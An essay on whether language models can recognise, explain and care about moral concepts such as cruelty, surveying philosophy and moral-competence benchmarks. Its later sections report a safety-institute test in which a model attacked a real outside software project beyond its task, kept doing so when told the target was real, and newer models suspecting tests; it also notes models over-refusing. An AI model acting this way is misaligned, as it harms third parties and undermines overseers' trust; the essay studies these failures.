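A model that worked to keep a bad goal might still describe the goal, quite accurately, as bad. People can do this too. Suppose a man with a stammer gives a toast at his sister's wedding. It takes him a long time, but he gets to the end. As he sits down, his cousin says, loudly enough for the whole table to hear, "Well, that was worth the wait." On paper the words are a compliment, but the remark is cruel. Dealing with it well takes four abilities:

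- Predicting: knowing that people who heard the remark would call it cruel.
- Applying: telling that it is cruel, even if nobody has judged a remark like it before.
- Explaining: seeing that it is cruel because it mocks him for something he can't help, just after he found the courage to speak.
- Caring: being moved by the cruelty, for instance by not saying such things.

Predicting whether people will call a remark cruel differs from judging whether it is cruel, because a whole group can be wrong. If the cousin is popular and everyone at the table laughs, a pollster could correctly predict that they will call the remark "just a joke", but it would still be cruel.

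Caring doesn't guarantee the other abilities. In *Moral Testimony*, Hills (2013) retells the philosopher Karen Jones's story of Peter, who is committed to opposing sexism but bad at recognising it. He can spot blatant cases, and he can sometimes see that a subtler case is sexist when someone explains why, but he can't work out the next subtle case himself. The cousin may understand what hurts people without caring about it, and could have chosen those words because she knew exactly how they would hurt.

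### Words that describe and evaluate

Philosophers call "cruel" a thick concept. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* traces the label to a 1985 book by the British philosopher Bernard Williams. Thin concepts such as "good" and "wrong" evaluate something without describing it much. Calling a remark cruel condemns it and also indicates roughly what is wrong with it. A remark can be bad because it is false or boring without being cruel.

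If "cruel" were simply a neutral description with disapproval added, a machine could learn the description and leave out the disapproval. The philosopher John McDowell argued that this can't be done:

1. If "cruel" split into a neutral description that fits exactly the cruel things and a negative attitude towards them, someone could learn which things are cruel without understanding what people have against them.
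2. Nobody can learn this, because extending the word to new cases takes an understanding of the evaluation.
3. So "cruel" doesn't split in this way.

The second premise is plausible because cruel acts look so unlike each other. They include the cousin's compliment, leaving a dog in a hot car, and returning a love letter with the spelling corrected. Causing pain doesn't distinguish them, since dentists also cause pain. McDowell and others think that the things an evaluative word covers have no neutral feature in common, a claim known as shapelessness. Someone who didn't know why people mind such acts couldn't tell which other acts are cruel.

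However, the stranger doesn't have to share the outlook. Many people reject the sexual morality behind the word "lewd" but can imagine it well enough to predict what its supporters will call lewd. The argument concerns someone who can't imagine it even that well.

Stephan Burton replies that a thick word can have separate descriptive and evaluative parts even if the outsider misapplies it. On his account, "cruel" might mean something like "bad in a certain way because of some particular instance of causing suffering". The outsider understands "causing suffering" but can't tell which instances are bad in that way, so he applies the word to dentists. But Burton needs to explain which instances count, and it is hard to see how anyone could do that without already understanding cruelty.

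Another reply is that a neutral pattern might exist even though nobody can state it. People used the word "water" correctly for thousands of years before chemists discovered that water is H₂O. Philosophers have failed to define "cruel" in neutral terms, which is some evidence that no such pattern exists. But the evidence is fairly weak, because the pattern might be too complicated to put into a sentence.

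The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that shapelessness is false if someone can master an evaluative word by way of non-evaluative similarities. Language models might find such similarities, since they are good at finding patterns that nobody can put into a sentence. If a model applied "cruel" well to new cases, that would show that text contains enough information to learn the word's use, but not that the similarities the model relied on were non-evaluative. Its training text is full of people pitying victims, making excuses and apologising, so it may group cruel acts by how people react to them, which is close to what McDowell said a competent user must do.

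Researchers could try to separate these possibilities by finding the directions in a model's activations that track whether a text presents something as bad. They could then delete those directions and check whether the model still recognises unfamiliar kinds of cruelty. If it did, a neutral pattern would probably be enough for recognition, provided the deletion was complete. Neither outcome would show that the model minds cruelty. A model that can imitate the outlook behind "lewd" has at most what the imaginative outsider has. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* makes the related point that models can answer from several incompatible moral perspectives and so need not have a stable one of their own. Novelists can also write from many perspectives, but they usually have opinions of their own.

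Badea and Artus (2021), in *Morality, Machines, and the Interpretation Problem*, argue that giving a machine the rule "never make a cruel remark" won't be enough, because no rule contains the criteria for its own application. They take the point from Ludwig Wittgenstein and illustrate it with American football. Early in the sport's history, players began linking arms in a V around the ball carrier and charging down the field. No rule forbade this "flying wedge", but it was dangerous and dull, so the sport banned it. The rules had never mentioned skill or flair, so people needed to value those things already to see that the tactic went against the point of the game.

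A ban on cruel remarks would leave the same kind of gap. A machine could comply by praising the stammering man so extravagantly that it embarrassed everyone. Adding a ban on excessive praise would give the machine another rule to interpret. Badea and Artus therefore want machines to learn partly by example. Examples are ambiguous too, since any set of them fits many different rules, but people seem to learn what "cruel" means largely from examples, usually successfully.

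### Being told that a remark was cruel

If a reliable friend tells a guest who missed the joke that the remark was unkind, the guest now knows that it was unkind but may not know why. Philosophers call this kind of statement moral testimony. Many of them find it odd to rely on moral testimony, for example to decide that eating meat is wrong only because a friend says so, though few object to taking a friend's word that animals can suffer.

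Hills explains the oddity by distinguishing moral knowledge from moral understanding. On this account, someone who understands why the cousin's remark was cruel can do the following in suitable circumstances:

- follow another person's explanation of why it was cruel;
- explain it in their own words;
- conclude that it was cruel from the fact that it mocked his stammer;
- pick out the mockery as the reason, given that it was cruel;
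- draw the right conclusion about a similar case, such as a teacher who tells a dyslexic pupil, after he has struggled through a page aloud, "We'll make an actor of you yet";
- give the right reason in that case too.

Peter can sometimes do the first of these with sexism, but not the fifth. Hills thinks testimony seldom passes on all of these abilities, because people acquire them by practice, the way they learn to ride a bicycle. Philosophers still dispute whether testimony can transmit moral understanding, according to Croce's *Moral Understanding, Testimony, and Moral Exemplarity* (2019).

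Understanding is useful because it carries over to new situations. Hills also thinks it affects how much credit an action deserves. Kant described two shopkeepers who both give correct change, one from duty and one because honesty is good for business. Hills adds a third, who gives correct change only because someone else said it was right. This shopkeeper may mean well, but Hills thinks the action has no moral worth because the reasons that make it right played no part in the choice. Julia Markovits disagrees. She argues that a patient who takes a medicine on a doctor's advice has a good reason to take it, and that someone who acts on good moral advice may likewise be acting for the right reason.

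A language model learns about cruelty from what people have written, which includes much more than verdicts on what is cruel. There are also arguments about whether a joke went too far, and novels in which nobody names the cruelty. The model has to predict new passages rather than simply store these, which is closer to practice than to taking someone's word. Children also learn the word "cruel" largely from what people say, so learning from others can't rule out understanding.

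Whether a model has Hills's abilities depends on how it handles new cases when nobody points out what matters. Several older models did significantly worse than people at this, according to MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence*. Producing reasons seems easier for them. On 100 selected cases, *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) counted 2.26 times as many considerations raised only by models as raised only by people. But a long list of considerations may not include the one that produced the verdict. A better check is to change the supposed reason and see whether the verdict changes. If the cousin says "worth the wait" to a guest who arrived late with the champagne, the remark is harmless teasing. A model that still calls it cruel was not relying on the stammer, whatever explanation it gave.

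The same distinction applies to people who consult a chatbot. In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett found that participants rated human advisers as more trustworthy than language models, but were equally persuaded by both in everyday dilemmas. If the cousin asks a chatbot whether she should apologise and simply accepts its "yes", she has gained testimony at best. Following its reasons may also make her better at noticing when she next owes someone an apology.

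In *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong*, Paulina Sliwa argues that Hills's account is too narrow because it can't explain why first-hand experience matters so much for moral understanding. A guest who also stammers may see what the remark did at once, and more fully than someone who can explain it fluently. This objection matters more for machines than the one about testimony, since a model can practise on new cases but may never have felt humiliated.

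### Judging correctly and not caring

Suppose the cousin understands perfectly well why her remark was cruel. Does it follow that she has any inclination to stop?

The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume held that beliefs alone never move anyone to act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006) gives the example of someone who believes an antibiotic will cure an infection. This belief won't get her to take it unless she also believes she has the infection, and either wants to be cured or thinks she ought to treat it. Hume's followers apply this to morality, holding that the belief that a remark would be cruel keeps someone quiet only if she also wants not to be cruel, or wants something else she would get by staying quiet, such as another invitation.

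Their main argument is that beliefs and desires have different "directions of fit". A belief is supposed to match the world, so evidence that it doesn't is a reason to give it up. A desire is for the world to change, so a mismatch is no reason to abandon it. If no mental state can have both directions of fit, no belief is also a desire.

McDowell and others reply that a moral belief can produce the desire to act, or move someone to act without one. People who resist temptation often say they did so because it was right, and don't mention a desire. Hume's followers answer that people are poor judges of their own motives. Neither argument is decisive, and the encyclopedia leaves the dispute open.

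Philosophers separately dispute whether moral judgment always comes with some motivation, wherever the motivation comes from. Internalists think that nobody can sincerely judge that she ought not to mock the man without being at least slightly inclined not to, though spite or depression may defeat the inclination. They point out that motivation usually follows judgment. If someone convinces the cousin that such jokes are wrong, most people would expect her to make fewer of them.

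Externalists explain this by saying that most people want to do what is right. Michael Smith, an internalist, objects that this gives good people the wrong motive. He thinks a kind guest cares about the man, and he calls it a fetish to care only about doing the right thing, whatever that turns out to be. Sigrún Svavarsdóttir answers that a person can care about both. Someone may start being considerate because she wants to be moral and then come to care about other people for their own sake.

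The hardest case for internalists is the amoralist, who makes moral judgments but is entirely unmoved by them. Suppose the cousin agrees that her remark was cruel and wrong, and explains why better than anyone else at the table, but doesn't care. Externalists think such people exist, and their usual examples include psychopaths and depressives (Bromwich 2013). Internalists typically reply that the amoralist isn't making a real moral judgment. R. M. Hare suggested that she uses moral words in an "inverted commas" sense, so that by "wrong" she means only "what other people call wrong".

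Hare's reply treats applying the concept as predicting what others will say. This works for a criminal who fakes remorse to get a shorter sentence, but less well for a cousin who notices cruelty that everyone else has missed, because no one has given a verdict she could repeat. Hare could say that the cousin is working out what the others would think if they paid more attention. But then she can apply the word correctly and lacks only the motivation, so refusing to call her conclusion a moral judgment looks like a choice of terminology. Both sides accept that someone can talk like the cousin and not care.

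The difference between beliefs and desires suggests a test for a model. Suppose its users all enjoy seeing people humiliated. A model with accurate beliefs about values should report their tastes correctly. If it only aims to please its users, it will also humiliate people for them. If it has something that works like a desire not to be cruel, it will report the same tastes but refuse to satisfy them. Knowledge of what hurts people can't produce this difference by itself, because it can be used to hurt them as well as to avoid hurting them.

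### Whether an AI can value anything

In *LLMs grasp morality in concept*, Pock, Ye and Moore (2023) argue that language models already grasp morality before developers train them on human preferences. In their theory, a value such as fairness is a "social object", made up of everything a society has connected with it over the society's history. A child learns some of these connections and adds others through how she uses the word. A model trained on enough of what people have written learns far more of them than any one person could. Preference training then "chisels away" the moral systems in the model and leaves the values of whoever did the training.

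They admit that written text is a poor record of some cultures, especially those with strong oral traditions, and that models lack intentions and don't give one context priority over another. The lack of priorities is a serious limitation because a society's whole use of "cruel" includes its use by the bully who says his victims are too sensitive, and anyone who applies the word has to decide whether he is right.

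Their theory also makes it hard for a model to be mistaken. They imagine a model that sees nothing wrong with helping a friend spread fake news, and suggest reading this as evidence of a moral outlook that exists in society instead of immediately correcting it. That may be a good way to study what people think, but if every verdict found in society counts as grasping morality, there is no difference between predicting what people will call cruel and telling what is cruel. The paper makes a good case that models can do the first and a weaker case that they can do the second, and it doesn't show that a model cares.

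Swoboda and Lauwaert (2024), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Embody Moral Values?*, focus more on action and argue against the view that technology is always neutral. Joseph Pitt, who defends that view, holds that values rank possible outcomes and motivate people to choose among them, and that a bridge does neither. Swoboda and Lauwaert accept his account of values but point out that an artificial agent does choose. Someone who values honesty ranks leaving a bookshop empty-handed above stealing a book, and acts on that ranking. An artificial agent can also contain such a ranking. Swoboda and Lauwaert report that in text-based games, agents with a built-in model of morality behaved more ethically than agents without one.

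An agent that ranked silence above the cousin's remark, and so kept silent, would do what a caring person does. It might still fail to see why silence was better, or choose badly when faced with a remark unlike any in its training. Swoboda and Lauwaert also set a modest standard, under which a technology embodies a value if its design gives good reason to expect results that fit the value. An agent can meet this standard even if the value belongs entirely to its designers, so the standard leaves open whether a trained goal can become the system's own.

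Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford, thinks all such systems lack something essential, which is the ability to feel. In *Moral zombies* (2021), she imagines creatures that behave exactly like people but feel nothing. They might give to charity without pleasure or insult someone without remorse. She argues that they would not be moral agents, and that algorithms resemble them. In her view, values are at most "items on a list" for a system without feelings, perhaps with numbers for their weights. A robot may offer to carry someone's shopping, but the person's aching arms do not give it a *reason* to help, because it has no idea what an ache is like and no wish to relieve one.

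Véliz doesn't require people to have felt every kind of pain. Someone who has never given birth can still sympathise with a woman in labour, because they know what some pain is like. Following Hume, she holds that without feelings nothing would move an agent to act morally. She also cites psychopaths, who can be highly intelligent and discuss moral arguments but lack guilt and sympathy. They do feel pain and pleasure, so she claims only that feeling is necessary, not that it is enough.

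Some of her descriptions of algorithms are out of date. She wrote that nobody can persuade an algorithm with reasons, only program it, but users now often change a chatbot's behavior by arguing with it. She could reply that the argument is just another input. Her main claim is about feeling, so better performance doesn't refute it.

In *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, Semler (2025) argues that none of Hills's abilities obviously requires feeling anything, since they consist of following, giving and extending explanations. A system could know that people in pain want it to stop, and how pain changes what they do, without knowing how pain feels. Many people understand why it is wrong to hurt an octopus, for example, though nobody knows what it is like to be one. Semler also argues that a desire is whatever combines with beliefs to produce action, whether or not it is felt. On this view,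 a system without feelings could want others to be well off, and it might be less selfish than people because it would have no pleasures of its own to protect.

Véliz can reply that everyone who sympathises with octopuses has felt pain. Semler concedes this, and also that no known being has moral understanding without any consciousness, so the claim that such a being could exist is partly speculative. Still, Semler seems right that Véliz needs to explain what a little first-hand pain adds to applying and explaining. Her case is stronger for caring, if caring means that another person's humiliation *feels* bad. But a system without feelings could care if caring means only that the humiliation reliably counts against an action.

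Véliz also worries that if people treat algorithms as moral agents, the companies behind them may escape blame. Suppose a chatbot that helps with wedding speeches suggests the cousin's line to the best man. Véliz would blame the people who designed and released the chatbot, since nobody can punish a system that feels nothing. But those people could be to blame even if the chatbot were a moral agent. A restaurant owner who trains waiters badly is partly responsible when one of them insults a guest, although the waiter is a moral agent.

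## How well language models judge moral cases

If a chatbot had talked the best man out of using the cousin's joke about a stammer, it would have given good advice, but perhaps only because people often write that such jokes are unkind. *A Roadmap for Evaluating Moral Competence in Large Language Models* (Haas, Bridgers and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature*, distinguishes moral performance, the ability to produce morally appropriate outputs, from moral competence, the ability to produce them on the basis of the considerations that matter. It also explains why competence is hard to test.

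The main obstacle to testing how well language models judge moral cases is the facsimile problem, which is that a model may only imitate moral reasoning. Its training text probably includes well-known test questions and discussions of their answers. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) describes an imitator as lacking stable commitments behind its reasoning. Moral decisions also depend on many considerations at once, whose importance varies with context. Reasonable people disagree about many cases, so there is often no single right answer to grade a model against.

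Haas and colleagues propose two kinds of test. Adversarial tests try to detect imitation by using unfamiliar cases in which imitating would lead a model to the wrong answer. According to a UAB Reporter profile (2026) of the philosopher Joshua May, a co-author, their example involves artificial insemination and a father who becomes a half-brother. Suppose a man who can't have children uses sperm from his own father, so the child he raises is genetically his half-brother. A model that relied on familiar wording might condemn this as incest, although no relatives have had sex and the mother is unrelated to either man.

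Confirmatory tests are meant to provide positive evidence of competence, for instance by changing the details of a story. May points out that lying to a spouse is usually wrong but usually fine if it protects a surprise party, and that it is no worse on a Tuesday than on a Monday. A competent model should therefore change its verdict if the lie protects a surprise party, but not if only the day is different. Testers also have to vary the format, because models have given opposite answers to the same question depending on whether it was multiple-choice or open-ended.

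A model that passed many such tests would probably be able to apply and explain moral concepts, not just predict what people will say. It might still not care, though. Better test questions can't remove disagreement between cultures, so Haas and colleagues suggest a global effort to develop tests for particular cultures. May doubts that current systems are morally competent but thinks future ones might be.

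### What most tests measure

In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that tested language models on ethics. All but one looked at the models' verdicts, and three quarters compared the verdicts with a reference answer, often from crowd workers or experts. Fewer than half asked the models for a justification. A third tested whether models could tell which facts of a case matter, and only three tested whether a model could recognise that it needed more information.

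Matching a reference answer mainly shows that a model can predict people's judgments, which may be wrong. Snoswell and colleagues prefer to ask whether a verdict falls within a reasonable range, whether the model reasons well and whether its judgments are consistent. Somebody still has to decide what counts as reasonable, but people who disagree about a case can often agree that some answers are unacceptable.

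They also object that nearly all the papers used stories with everything irrelevant already removed. Only one paper gave models a raw stream of information, which came from text-based games.

In 2024, Mehdi Khamassi and colleagues distinguished weak from strong alignment with human values. A weakly aligned system gives statistically satisfactory answers in common situations. Strong alignment requires understanding what people intend and what their actions will cause, so that the system can recognise a threat to a value. Khamassi and colleagues showed that ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot missed some such threats. The versions they tested are long out of date, and a handful of prompts can show that failures occur but not how common they are.

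### Relevant facts among irrelevant ones

In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) ran two larger experiments to test how much editing stories helps models. The first used 12 stories from published collections. One states exactly what is at stake: a reviewer with many followers finds that a company's new product is poor and possibly harmful, and must choose between criticising it publicly and protecting her relationship with the company.

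Six models and 22 lay people answered the same questions about such stories. They listed up to five morally relevant features, divided 100 points among them by importance, explained why each mattered, recommended an action and named any further information that would help. The researchers picked the best human answer to each story. Then 590 other people compared pairs of answers on each of the five abilities.

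The analysis scored each model relative to the lay people's answers, using the same kind of formula as a reward model. GPT-4o scored 0.33 for identifying relevant features, which means it would win about 58% of comparisons with a lay person.

The second experiment used 12 new stories that avoided morally loaded words and included plenty of irrelevant detail. In one, Ethan volunteers at a cat rescue and visits a household that wants to adopt a cat. The day is warm, a train passes and boxes cover the floors. Three thin children in clothes with holes try to hug him. He reports that the home is unsuitable for a cat and tells his boss what he saw. She tells him to keep it to himself. The story never mentions neglect, so the reader has to notice that the children may need help.

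Professional philosophers also took part, and 586 people judged the answers. The table lists every model that differed significantly from lay people, with the share of comparisons it would win.

| Ability | Published stories | New stories with irrelevant details |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying relevant features | GPT-4o 58%, o1 56%, DeepSeek V3 54%, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 53% | Claude 41%, Gemini 1.5 Flash 45%, DeepSeek 47% |
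| Weighing them | GPT-4o 57%, o1 56%, Claude 54% | Claude 42%, Gemini 46% |
| Giving reasons | GPT-4o 54% | None |
| Reaching a conclusion | Llama 3.3 55% | None |
| Naming missing information | DeepSeek 55%, Llama 55%, GPT-4o 54%, Gemini 54% | Gemini ahead |

No model did significantly worse than lay people on the published stories. On the new ones, three of the six models did worse at identifying what mattered, but all six gave reasons and drew conclusions about as well as people. This suggests that the models sometimes failed to notice a consideration but could reason about it once they had it.

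The experiments don't isolate the cause, because the new stories differed in two ways. They contained irrelevant details, and they were unpublished, so no model could have been trained on them. Testing models on the same new stories with and without the details would separate the two explanations. The measured differences are also modest, and 12 stories is a small sample.

The judges are another weak point. They rated philosophers no higher than lay people on any ability. Training in philosophy may not help with such cases, or picking the best lay answers may have closed the gap. But the judges may also have been unable to recognise better reasoning, or may have responded to style, as Kilov and colleagues acknowledge.

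### Whether newer models see through the clutter

*A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (Kilov, Guyot and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up, avoided human judges by testing whether a model's answer stays the same when it should. The researchers asked eight models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to list the morally relevant features of 1,000 stories, then to do it again after adding irrelevant details, a short unrelated anecdote or an unrelated chat. Another program turned the lists into vectors and measured their similarity, with 1 as the highest possible score.

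The lists of features a model gave for the plain and cluttered versions of a story had an average similarity of 0.80 to 0.86, depending on the model. Lists for unrelated stories scored 0.57 to 0.69. A very small model from 2024 sometimes did no better on the cluttered versions than other models did on unrelated stories, so the measure can detect failure. The clutter often changed how many features a model listed, but apparently not what they were about.

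This is good evidence that current models are harder to distract than a very small one, but weaker evidence that they would notice the children in the cat story. The researchers favoured stories whose wording scored highest on a dictionary of moral language, whereas the earlier experiment had removed such language. The score also averages over a whole list, so it could stay high even if a model left out one crucial item. A stable list can also be consistently wrong, and the researchers accept that their method can't establish that an answer is correct.

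A model can also list the same features but weigh them differently. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* cites a study by Shaw and colleagues in which irrelevant emotional material shifted models' moral judgments by more than 30%, even when the case was fairly clear. The similarity test used anecdotes from that study but measured only the lists of features, so the two results are compatible.

### Marking the reasoning

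Chiu, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *MoReBench*, had 53 specialists in moral philosophy write 23,018 criteria for grading models' reasoning about 1,000 moral cases. In some cases a person wants advice, such as whether to eat an unappealing meal a friend has cooked. In others the AI itself has to act, such as by deciding whether to bend reporting rules to get scarce medicine to sick children. Each criterion has a weight from 3, for something a good answer must include, down to −3, for something it must avoid. An automated judge checked the written reasoning of 14 models against the criteria for 500 of the cases.

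| What the criteria check | Average share satisfied |
|---|---|
| Avoiding harmful or illegal advice | 81.1% |
| Reasoning clearly | 53.6% |
| Identifying relevant considerations | 52.7% |
| Helping someone decide what to do | 50.1% |
| Weighing considerations against each other | 47.9% |

Some failures had little to do with values. In a case about AI chess tutors, Gemini 2.5 Pro missed that pupils who rely on the tutor may think less for themselves and so play worse in an upcoming tournament. But a model's results in mathematics and coding did not predict its score on the moral cases.

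When asked to reason within a particular moral theory, the models did best with Kant's ethics of duty (65.9%) and Bentham's utilitarianism (64.8%), compared with 58.0% for Aristotle's virtue ethics. An adviser that is better at some theories than others may neglect considerations that matter to the person seeking advice, even when that person asks for them to be considered.

The low scores in the table are hard to interpret. For closed models such as GPT-5, the researchers generally had only a summary of the reasoning, which may leave out parts of it. Smaller models often beat larger ones from the same company, possibly because they wrote out more steps and so had more chances to satisfy a criterion. Experts who wrote high-quality answers to 30 of the cases averaged only 0.53 to 0.55 out of a possible 1, so a score far below the maximum doesn't by itself indicate poor reasoning.

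*Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* asked models to write the grading criteria, as the philosophers had done. On 100 cases, criteria from three leading models covered 84–89% of what the philosophers had included, while the same models' ordinary answers had scored 68–72%. The study also found that 44% of the human-written rubrics broke the benchmark's rule about generality. Rewriting those rubrics raised the models' scores by 18.4 points on average.

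These results show that the models had more information about the cases than their ordinary answers included. But Llama 3.2, with three billion parameters, covered 81% of the philosophers' criteria, almost as many as Gemini 2.5 Pro, although its own answers scored 54%. Identifying what a good analysis should mention seems to be much easier for a model than writing one.

### Consistency and unjust rules

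In *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, Lazar considers moral reasoning about single written cases "either solved or solvable". He now worries more about whether a model's judgments fit together, because a model that can justify any verdict may not be guided by its justifications.

His group tested this with 100 series of seven statements, in which each statement offers more of something good than the one before. One series might run from curing ten people to curing a million. Models repeatedly chose between each statement and an unrelated alternative. If a model's preferences are coherent, curing more people should never make the statement win less often. The best models scored 70–80% for coherence, while one that had completed only the first stage of training scored 10%. Lazar suspects that models are more coherent on topics close to their later training, which would be a reason to distrust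 them in unfamiliar situations.

The group also tested whether models can recognise rules that don't deserve obedience. OpenAI's GPT models refused to help people get round absurd or unjust rules nearly as often as they refused requests that deserved refusal. Grok, by contrast, helped with many obviously harmful requests. Claude and Gemini distinguished the cases better but also refused too often. A model that treats every rule alike isn't responding to the reasons for having it. Lazar attributes these failures to the later stages of training rather than a lack of ability.

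### From judging to acting

Lazar distinguishes recognising moral reasons from being disposed to act on them, and written cases test only the recognition.

A UK AI Security Institute test in July 2026 provided evidence about how language models behave. The institute asked Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, to retrieve protected information from a simulated network. When its first attempts failed, the model attacked a real software project outside the test, though the attack did no harm.

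In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), the institute describes how it then replayed the episode from a summary of what the model had done so far. In some replays the researchers let the model carry on, and in others they asked it whether carrying on would be harmful. The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* reports that they repeatedly edited the summary to make clear that the target was a real person unconnected to the test. This did not lower the rate of attacks. Yet when the researchers asked the model separately, it often answered that attacking would be harmful.

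The model's reasoning often treated the target as simulated, although it had been told otherwise, and its mistakes about whether targets were real all favoured continuing. The institute calls this "motivated reasoning". These mistakes don't rule out indifference. If a hunter hears that there is a hiker in the bushes and keeps concluding that it must be a deer, people will doubt that he cares enough about the hiker. In these replays, harm to someone did not count reliably against an action, which caring requires even in the sense that doesn't involve feeling.

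The result varied between models. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that when Anthropic replayed the episode from one point, Mythos 5 began the attack 83% of the time, compared with 0–13% for three other models. Anthropic had switched off some of its usual safeguards for the original test. The institute found that newer Claude models attacked less often but more often said they were being tested. If suspicion of a test held them back, they might behave worse in real use.

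Snoswell and colleagues had already argued that models' moral understanding far exceeds their moral behaviour. They see the gap as an opportunity, because developers could use this understanding to train models to behave better. For example, a model that reliably recognises harmful conduct could grade another model's actions during training. The grader would have to detect harm in a long record of mostly irrelevant steps, and the older models did this badly with the new stories.

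### Advisers and agents

The UAB Reporter quotes May on studies in which many people preferred an AI's ethical reasoning to that of the *New York Times* column The Ethicist. Popularity is a poor reason to trust a model's moral advice, because training on human preferences already pushes models towards answers that people like. There is stronger evidence that models can list relevant considerations than that they weigh them well. So a user will probably get more from asking "What am I overlooking?" than "Was I wrong?", provided they do the weighing themselves.

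People who ask for advice also leave out details. A woman who joked about her cousin's stammer might write, "I joked that my cousin's toast was worth the wait, and now he won't speak to me." Without knowing about the stammer, a model could reasonably call the joke harmless. A good adviser would ask why he took it so badly. Four of the six older models were better than lay people at naming information missing from the published stories, but the researchers had explicitly asked them for it. A more useful test would check whether a model asks for missing information before giving its verdict.

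An agent, meaning a model that carries out tasks by itself, has to notice moral problems without being asked, while working on something else. The Mythos 5 replays also suggest that an agent that answers well when asked whether a step is harmful won't necessarily act well. Developers therefore need to test what agents do in long, realistic tasks, preferably ones the agents can't distinguish from real work.

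Lazar argues that outside controls don't remove the need for moral judgment, because a program that monitors an agent must itself recognise what is wrong. This is true of monitors but not of every control. An agent with no connection to the outside world can't attack a stranger's project, however badly it reasons, but it also can't do much of the work people want agents for.
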